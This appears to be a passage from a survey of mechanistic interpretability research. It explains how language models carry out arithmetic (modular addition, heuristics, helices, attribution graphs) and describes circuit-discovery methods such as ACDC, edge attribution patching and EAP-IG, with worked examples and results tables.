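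This is close to the reversal test that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument suggests, and GPT-2 small fails it. Its circuit seems to favour a larger number whenever the text looks like a range or a sequence, without representing which of the two years has to be later. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorization and generalization. The outputs are rule-like over a fairly wide set of prompts, but the evidence that the circuit runs an algorithm for comparing two numbers is weak.

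### Exact addition on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic alone can do much better. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, but with 113 hours. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got almost all the others right.

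It does this with trigonometry. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around a circle. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and for each one it goes through these steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into points on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and MLP find the point for the sum, using cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching identity for the sine.
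3. The last matrices give each possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Each answer's logit adds its scores for the five values of *k*. A single value would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, but with *k* = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, this wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4 and the right answer gets 5.

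The researchers checked these steps by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed simple polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the polynomials did not change accuracy and raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Keeping only the logit components at the five key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, and removing any one of those frequencies raised it significantly. This is much stronger evidence for an algorithmic reading than there is for the greater-than circuit, because the formulas were precise enough to replace the parts they described.

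Unlike addition taught at school, this method uses no digits or carrying. Every quantity in it is graded, and the exact answer is the one with the highest total, so graded parts can carry out an exact rule. This does not show that the method is symbolic. As with induction heads, only the pairs were new. Each number had already appeared in training, and a 114th number would have no embedding.

During part of training, the network also held both a table of memorized answers and an algorithm. It first memorized the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the trigonometric circuit formed while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Then weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized solution, and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

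According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition.

### Heuristics or a helix?

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers disagree about what exactly they learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". As in the greater-than circuit, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the later MLPs produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the circuit to reproduce most of the model's performance.

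Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can describe, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when a result has a particular last digit, or when the two operands are equal. For each operator, the researchers matched 91 per cent of the top 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the heuristic covered at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated it most.

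A few weak heuristics can together single out one answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 130 to 160. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third narrows these to 158, the correct answer.

Two knockout experiments support this account. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. Removing neurons from several heuristics that apply to a given problem reduced accuracy on it far more than removing the same number from heuristics that do not apply. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorization. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the other three models, the heuristics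 developed gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models from the earlier study, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argue that the residual stream in these models represents a number as a position on a line and on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This shape, which they call a generalized helix, takes nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

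On this account, the models add numbers by adding angles. For 36 + 59, on the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, so the sum is at 15, which is the same point as 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at 95, which is consistent with the 5 on the first circle.

To test the representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the first number changed, then restored some or all of the original number's representation. Restoring the whole residual stream at that number raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the nine-coordinate fit raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the stream varies most. So the model seems to use this shape for addition. The fit was less adequate for some other tasks, including integer division.

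In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the middle MLPs combine the two helices, which is the addition itself, but they suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities like those in the small network. The evidence is therefore good for the addition's inputs and output, but poor for how the model computes the sum.

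### Features and attribution graphs

A third line of work studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs' neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder, because single neurons are often polysemantic. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

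The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to another feature adds 3 to that feature's input. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed so that these contributions can simply be added, which means the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. They prune the weak edges and group similar features by hand.

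Such a graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In tests on a smaller model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The graphs are therefore hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing features inside the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

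### Adding 36 and 59

For "36+59=", the graph divides into two main paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5.
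3. At the output, the two combine. The numbers near 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

In the school method, a child adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1. The model instead gets the tens digit from its size estimate, and neither path in the graph contains a carried 1. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85, the nearest number ending in 5, so we would expect some of the model's errors to be off by exactly ten. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method.

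The model adds 6 and 9 by looking up the answer, as people do when they have memorized their single-digit sums. This lookup by itself is not an operation over variables, since 6 + 9 has its own entry. But the model uses this entry in many places. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ends, and in a list of costs that rise by a fixed amount. It is active again in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

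In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards an answer of 9 and also feed the multiplication that gives 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. A symbolic reading requires this kind of reuse. However, the researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them, and how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unknown. To solve problems that use letters for the numbers, the model would also have to bind values to variables.

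### Greater-than by a second method

Hanna and colleagues had already worked out the greater-than circuit by patching, so it can be used to check attribution graphs. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and drew the graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then measured how the most influential features affected each end year, for every start year.

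The two methods broadly agree that the most influential features make the model more likely to output large numbers and less likely to output small ones, and that many of these features are in the later layers. Again, no single feature has to compute the whole rule.

They differ over the parts. The highest-ranked feature for one of the likely answers favours years above about 60, almost regardless of the start year. A second affects the output only when the start year is between 06 and 14, and a third only when it is 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the wrong direction. Another favours even end years after odd start years and, in ordinary text, is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

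These narrow features make the mechanism look more like a collection of special cases than the patching results did. Some of that difference may come from the methods. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many, so a feature that matters only for 1711 would stand out more in Goodfire's selection. The transcoder is also trained to keep few features active, which could split one broad preference into several narrow ones. The agreement between the two studies supports the idea that partial preferences add up to a cutoff, but we can't tell from either method what the mechanism's natural parts are.

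### No algorithm, or one described too finely?

The case against calling this an algorithm is that nobody has found a procedure in these models that would work for every number. Some neurons fail to respond to problems their heuristics should cover, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics pushed slightly less towards the right answer on problems the model got wrong. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator are also unique to that operator. If the full explanation is a list of thousands of such neurons, calling it an algorithm does not seem to add much.

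However, a list of neurons might be the wrong level of description. The modular-addition network would also look like a bag of heuristics if its neurons were sorted by what activates them. Each neuron follows waves of one frequency and none adds two numbers by itself, but together they carry out a short algorithm. The two accounts of larger models may overlap in the same way. For example, a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 can be described as a heuristic or as reading the circle that repeats every 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

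Those formulas show that the finer description does not rule out the coarser one, but to establish it, researchers would need to show how the MLPs get from two helices to a third, as Nanda and colleagues did for the small network. The evidence was also weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours heuristics as the explanation for its own task, but notes that the same model may also use exact computation and that its methods cannot rule this out. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats how language models carry out arithmetic as still an open question.

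The studies of heuristics and helices both used single-token numbers. School arithmetic works digit by digit, so a model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to it. Using single-token numbers also limits what the helix can show about symbols. In GPT-J, the representation changes abruptly at 100, although an operation over variables should not depend on how many digits a number has. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of additions right in the helix study, which used numbers below 100, but only 23 per cent in the heuristics study, which used numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, so the larger numbers may not explain the whole drop. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent right on the wider range.

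## Automatic circuit discovery with ACDC, 2023

Researchers found the indirect-object and greater-than circuits by hand, using the results of each patching experiment to choose the next. This takes a lot of time and depends on their intuition about where to look. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to do the patching automatically.

They first compared several earlier studies and found that the researchers had all followed roughly the same three steps:

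1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric for how well the model does it.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model, which determines the graph.
3. Patch nodes and edges repeatedly, to remove as many unnecessary ones as possible.

The researchers then repeated these steps with slightly different prompts or a different graph until they were satisfied with their explanation. ACDC automates only the third step. Someone still has to choose the behaviour, the clean and corrupted prompts, the metric and the graph, and then work out what the remaining parts do.

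### The algorithm

Let *G* be the model's full graph and *H* the part of it that ACDC has not yet removed. When *H* runs on a clean prompt, every removed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with *H* equal to *G*.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, which puts the output first and every other node after all the nodes it feeds.
3. Take the next node, *v*, and go through its incoming edges one at a time.
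4. For the edge from *w* to *v*, run *H* without that edge and call the result *H*′.
5. If *D*(*G*‖*H*′) − *D*(*G*‖*H*) < *τ*, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
6. After the last node, return *H*.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the subgraph, averaged over the prompts. For one prompt, it is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the vocabulary, where *p* is a token's probability under the full model and *q* is its probability under the subgraph. If the full model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the subgraph gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19. ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the divergence by less than the threshold *τ*.

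ACDC works backwards, so it determines which of a node's outgoing edges to keep before it reaches the node. If it has removed all of them, the node can no longer affect the predictions, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

In an invented example, heads A and B are in a model's first layer and head C is in its second. All three feed the output, and A and B also feed C, to which they supply the same information. (The example omits the edges from the input.) With *τ* = 0.1, a run might go like this:

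| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| B to output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| A to output | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | remove |
| B to C | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 | remove |
| A to C | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | keep |

The circuit runs from A to C to the output. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would also have kept the edge from A to the output, and with a threshold of 1 it would have removed every edge.

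The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects the circuit it finds. Suppose it tries the edge from A to C before the edge from B to C. Removing A's edge raises the divergence by only 0.01 because B still supplies the information, so ACDC removes that edge and keeps B's. The circuit is now B to C to output, and neither result shows that the other head does the same job. Conmy and colleagues found this problem in a toy transformer they had built to compute the OR of two heads, where ACDC kept only one. Wang and colleagues' completeness test can reveal such an omission, but ACDC does not include that test.

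By default, ACDC tries edges from later layers first and, within each layer, starts with higher-numbered heads. On one task, the researchers got better results by starting with lower-numbered heads. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the quality of the results on that task depended partly on an arbitrary choice.

The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total. The final divergence in the example is 0.09, but in a graph with 32,000 edges, thousands of removals that each pass the test could add up to a large change. Researchers therefore still have to check how faithful the finished circuit is.

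### Comparison with circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues adapted two older methods to compare with ACDC. Subnetwork Probing gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values. It adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few components as possible, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. The researchers dropped the separate classifier that the original version trained to read linguistic information from the model. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each component would change the metric, then keeps the components with the highest scores.

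Five of the six test tasks had a known circuit. Three of these were indirect objects, greater-than, and a docstring task, in which a small attention-only model completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. The other two used compiled models, meaning that software had translated a short program directly into each transformer's weights. One model calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. The sixth task was induction in a two-layer model, for which the researchers had no complete circuit to compare with.

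Each threshold gives a different circuit, so the researchers tried many thresholds. For each, they calculated the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC kept and the share of all other edges that it wrongly kept. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for guessing.

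| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC with the task's own metric | ACDC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Compiled: share of "x" | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | – | 1.000 |

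The first three columns of scores use corrupted inputs. For the language tasks, the methods used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the compiled models, which do not output word probabilities, they used the distance from the right answer. With these settings, ACDC did best on all three language tasks. It also led when the researchers scored nodes instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods because they select nodes. With other settings the ranking often changed, and the researchers call the overall comparison between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing mixed.

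The result in the paper's abstract comes from the greater-than task. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five types of component in their circuit. However, the ACDC paper's version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

This run also used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, with a single threshold of about 0.016. Across all thresholds, ACDC scored 0.461 with that metric, slightly worse than guessing. So ACDC can find a very clean part of the circuit, but a researcher who didn't already know the circuit would have had little reason to choose that metric and threshold.

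One ACDC run on the indirect-object task used 50 sentences from a single template and took eight minutes on one graphics processor. It returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and these came from three of their seven classes of head. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### What ACDC missed

The indirect-object circuit includes negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. If ACDC uses the logit difference as its metric, it removes these heads at every threshold, because removing them improves the score. In some runs the resulting subgraph had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model.

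The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this because it rises whenever the predictions move away from the model's, whether they get better or worse. But ACDC still found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. At one such threshold, it kept 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues count these as mistakes, though some may be real parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed.

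Tests on the compiled models show that ACDC's accuracy depends heavily on the replacement values. Clean and corrupted lists have the same positions, so swapping values between them preserves all information about position, and components that use only position seem unnecessary. The researchers therefore scrambled the position vectors in the corrupted data, but the scores were still poor. When they used zeros as the replacement values instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. Zeros worsened results on the language tasks, however, lowering the score on indirect objects from 0.869 to 0.539. Someone studying a new behaviour has no known circuit for testing which replacement works better.

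The hand-found circuits are also an unreliable standard for judging ACDC's results. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. Some of these edges probably do nothing. On the docstring task, ACDC found head 1.0, which was missing from the main hand-found circuit but which the earlier researchers later added to improve its performance. ACDC also left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant to the test prompts.

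Matching the hand-found circuit does not make a circuit faithful to the model either. The docstring circuit that most resembled the hand-found one had 34 edges, while the hand-found one had 37. The full model's mean logit difference between right and wrong argument names was 0.48, but this circuit's was −1.7 and the hand-found circuit's was −1.6, so both gave wrong names higher logits on average. A larger ACDC circuit with 98 edges reached 0.32. The highest recovery score in the comparison, 0.982, was therefore for matching a circuit that cannot do the task when the rest of the model is corrupted.

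On the induction task, the researchers measured how closely circuits of various sizes matched the model's predictions, which did not require a known correct circuit. ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits of more than 20 edges. As a control, the researchers then tested whether the methods would find circuits that do not exist. They shuffled the weights within the model's layers, which destroyed its ability to do induction but kept general properties such as the average size of its activations. They then used each method to search this "reset" network for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's predictions.

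All the methods did much better on the trained network, so they were detecting something the model had learned. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made some progress on the reset network when they used zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made less progress with corrupted values. This suggests that they are somewhat more likely than ACDC to report a circuit that the network doesn't use. Searching over many combinations of parts can be a kind of training, since a combination may produce the right outputs even if the network never used it that way.

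### A wiring diagram without an explanation

ACDC returns a list of edges. An edge between two heads shows that the model uses what the first head sends to the second, but not what information is sent. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers both a position and a name, and Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to tell these apart. ACDC would return the same edge if the heads sent only one of the two.

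Conmy and colleagues explain this limit by comparing ACDC with causal scrubbing, a method for testing detailed hypotheses about what each part of a network represents. ACDC considers only hypotheses about whether each path matters. This keeps the search manageable, but its hypotheses cannot specify what a node represents, such as which name is repeated.

They also describe a study that shows how researchers can divide the work with ACDC. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) used ACDC to investigate how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The graph had separate nodes for important words, and ACDC found that MLP 7 at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. This was surprising because "is" doesn't indicate gender. The model seems to collect information about Dave at that word before using it later. ACDC located the important connections,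 and Mathwin and colleagues then explained the circuit by checking the heads' attention patterns in ordinary runs and doing further path patching.

ACDC's output alone is not evidence for an algorithmic reading, let alone a symbolic one. The greater-than circuit would have an edge from head 9.1 to MLP 9 whether that MLP compares two numbers or looks up each start year in a table. ACDC can still help researchers narrow down which parts to test. They can also find circuits for several versions of a task and check whether the circuits match. If an operation works the same way for all values, the same parts should carry it out when only the values change.

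### Later search methods

Researchers still use ACDC as a baseline. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, runs it on the docstring task alongside newer methods. Many of these newer methods use gradients to estimate the effects of edges quickly, while others change what the search covers or how it proceeds.

ACDC usually treats an edge as present at every token position or at none, so it could not separate the two jobs that head 1.4 does at different positions in the docstring model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from adding up an edge's effects over positions. An edge with an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0 and looks useless. An edge with an effect of 2 at a single position ranks below one with an effect of 1.5 at each of two positions, although 2 is the largest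 single effect. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, two rankings of edges, one in which positive and negative effects could cancel and one in which they could not, differed in 17 per cent of the top hundredth of edges. Rankings by the same method from different samples of prompts differed in only 4 per cent.

Scoring each position separately is simple if every prompt has the same form, but a prompt containing "Black Plague" is one word longer than the same prompt with "war". Haklay and colleagues therefore divided prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject", and treated each span as one position. They had another language model propose the spans, and found that it did better when told which tokens most influenced the model under study. In the greater-than task, it then separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as a human had done, instead of putting all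 four in one span.

The position-aware circuits had far fewer edges than ordinary ones and were as faithful on greater-than, indirect object identification and a test of gender bias. But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method cannot combine an active sentence with a passive one in which the roles appear in reverse order.

A different problem is that ACDC never reconsiders an edge after removing it. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, replaced this greedy search with an evolutionary one. Their program samples many candidate circuits, scores each as a whole, and samples the next batch from around the best. The score to be minimised is

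|*C*| + 100 · Σ max(0, *T* − *S*),

where |*C*| is the number of components, *S* is the circuit's performance on a measure and *T* is the target for that measure. Dropping a component is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.01 in performance below the target.

They tested this on a transformer that takes numerical data and writes a formula to fit them, and looked for the parts that produce operators such as "sin" and "log". The evolutionary search generally found smaller circuits than a greedy search that removed one component at a time. Two of the greedy circuits also failed on new equations where the evolutionary ones passed. But only 13 of the 28 circuits met the researchers' criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and the circuits contained between 40 and 78 per cent of the model's components. One circuit that passed ranked "log" first on 66 per cent of the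 equations that required it, against 31 per cent for the whole model, so it did not closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

Edge pruning also avoids ACDC's dependence on order. It applies the idea behind Subnetwork Probing to edges, adjusting a number for every edge at once. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits edge pruning finds in GPT-2 have less than half as many edges as ACDC's at equal faithfulness, and the method has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters. But researchers have to choose how strongly to penalise extra edges, how fast to adjust the numbers and what values to start them at.

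### Choosing the examples

All these methods return one circuit for each set of prompts, which assumes that the model handles every prompt in the set the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing two clearly different tasks. One was addition. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name what box D contains, given that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C.

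| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search on the mixed prompts mostly joined the two tasks' separate circuits together. Of the resulting circuit's edges, 98 per cent were in at least one of the separate circuits, and only 28 per cent were in both. Judged by its faithfulness score alone, the circuit looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks well.

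The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the subject matter or the number of items, and compared 136 pairs of circuits in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit was about as faithful on the other version's prompts as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs this was true of only one of the two circuits, and in 7 it was true of neither. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, found using questions about the first object in a list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the model retrieved every object by one operation over variables, we would expect the circuit to transfer better. But the circuits contained only the top 5 per cent of edges, and larger ones might transfer better.

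To address this, they estimate which edges matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction, this mostly separated the two versions, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions. Random grouping produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, where the differences were smaller, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups within each task, so for now the method is more useful for suggesting differences than for establishing them.

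### Learning to find circuits

ACDC runs a new search for each behaviour. In *MechRL* (2026), a program learns by trial and error which edges to remove, and is rewarded for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, it recovered faithful circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on, without a new search.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, instead trained a network on examples of correct circuits. To make the examples, they compiled programs into transformer weights, then used further training to produce new transformers with the same circuits but more natural-looking weights. This avoids the unreliable answer key, because the researchers know each circuit in advance. The network learned from 25 of these transformers and predicted which edges belonged to the circuit in 16 others, with a median area under the ROC curve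 of 0.946.

The network can use information about neighbouring edges when it scores an edge, which matters because edges can interact. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the invented example above, removing either A's or B's edge to C raises the divergence by 0.01, and removing both raises it by 0.87, so the interaction is 0.85. ACDC misses one of the edges because it tests them one at a time.

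Even so, when the researchers stopped the network from passing information between edges, the median fell only to 0.926. A second method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950, so learning from other models saved effort without improving accuracy. The largest test model had 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small, and the researchers limit their conclusions to artificial models of this kind. They cannot train the network on ordinary language models because nobody has correct circuits for those models.

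## Gradient-based discovery and the case for faithfulness, 2024

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one once on 1,000 prompts means processing more than 32 million prompts. Each run takes longer in a larger model, and doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of edges, because every node feeds every later one.

In 2023, Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients instead of measuring them one by one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP).

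### Estimating every edge at once

Take an edge from node *u* to node *v*. Let *z* be the output of *u* on the clean prompt and *z′* its output on the corrupted one. Let *L* be a loss, usually the task's metric with its sign reversed, so that a higher loss means worse performance. Patching the edge adds *z′* − *z* to the input of *v*. If the loss were a linear function of that input, it would change by exactly

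(*z′* − *z*)ᵀ ∇*ᵥL*,

where ∇*ᵥL* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, computed on the clean prompt. Real models are not linear, so this is only the first-order term of a Taylor series, and it is accurate only when the change is small.

In an invented example, *u* writes (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at *v* is (−0.5, 3). The difference is (−2, 0), so the estimated rise in loss is 1. The loss is more sensitive to the second number, but corruption doesn't change it, so it adds nothing to the score.

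The method is fast because the input to *v* is a sum, so all the edges into *v* share one gradient. Two forward passes give *z* and *z′* for every node, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes replace more than 32,000 for each pair of prompts.

Syed and colleagues compared how well EAP and ACDC recovered circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did better on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, while ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence did better on the docstring task. EAP's good results are surprising because its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the docstring task, the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects, and Syed and colleagues judged them to be about twice the true size. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

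### When the gradient is zero

A linear estimate fails badly where the loss has levelled off. Suppose an edge carries a single number *x*, and the loss is −min(*x*, 2.5), so it falls until *x* reaches 2.5 and then stays flat. If *x* is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge raises the loss from −2.5 to 0. But the gradient at *x* = 5 is zero, so EAP scores the edge (0 − 5) · 0 = 0.

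Hanna and colleagues solved this with integrated gradients, a technique Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017 for measuring which parts of an input matter. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. With five steps, *x* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, so the score is (0 − 5) · (−0.4) = 2. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of 2.5.

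In a language model, the points in between are blends of the two prompts. Let *e* and *e′* be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* the number of steps. The score of the edge is then

(*z′* − *z*)ᵀ · (1/*m*) · Σ ∇*ᵥL*(*e′* + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e′*)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*.

Hanna and colleagues call this method EAP-IG. With *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, the second word of "The keys on the cabinet" becomes a vector that is 40 per cent "keys" and 60 per cent "key". The model can process this vector even though it doesn't correspond to any word. The last step always uses the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with *m* = 1 is the same as ordinary EAP.

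Integrated gradients normally takes between 20 and 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues found that three were about as good as fifty, and used five to be safe. They suggest that so few are enough because the clean and corrupted prompts are close together, unlike a photograph and the black image researchers often compare it with, and because the scores may not need to be accurate. A simpler method, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, did worse than EAP-IG only on subject–verb agreement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from measuring gradients at any point besides the clean prompt.

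Blending also lets researchers use the KL divergence as the loss, which works for any task and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. On the clean prompt, before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. On a blended prompt, the predictions differ from the normal ones, so the gradient is informative.

### Results on six tasks

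Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small. The scores below are logit differences for the indirect-object, gender-bias and capitals tasks, and probability differences for the rest.

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected answer | Corruption | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave … to | Mary | second "John" becomes another name | 3.80 | 0.03 |
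| Gender bias | The nurse said that | she | "nurse" becomes "man" | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | 42 or later | 41 becomes 01 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Capital to country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | another capital | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "keys" becomes "key" | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Hypernyms (broader categories) | diamonds, and other | gems | "diamonds" becomes "cars" | 0.21 | −0.07 |

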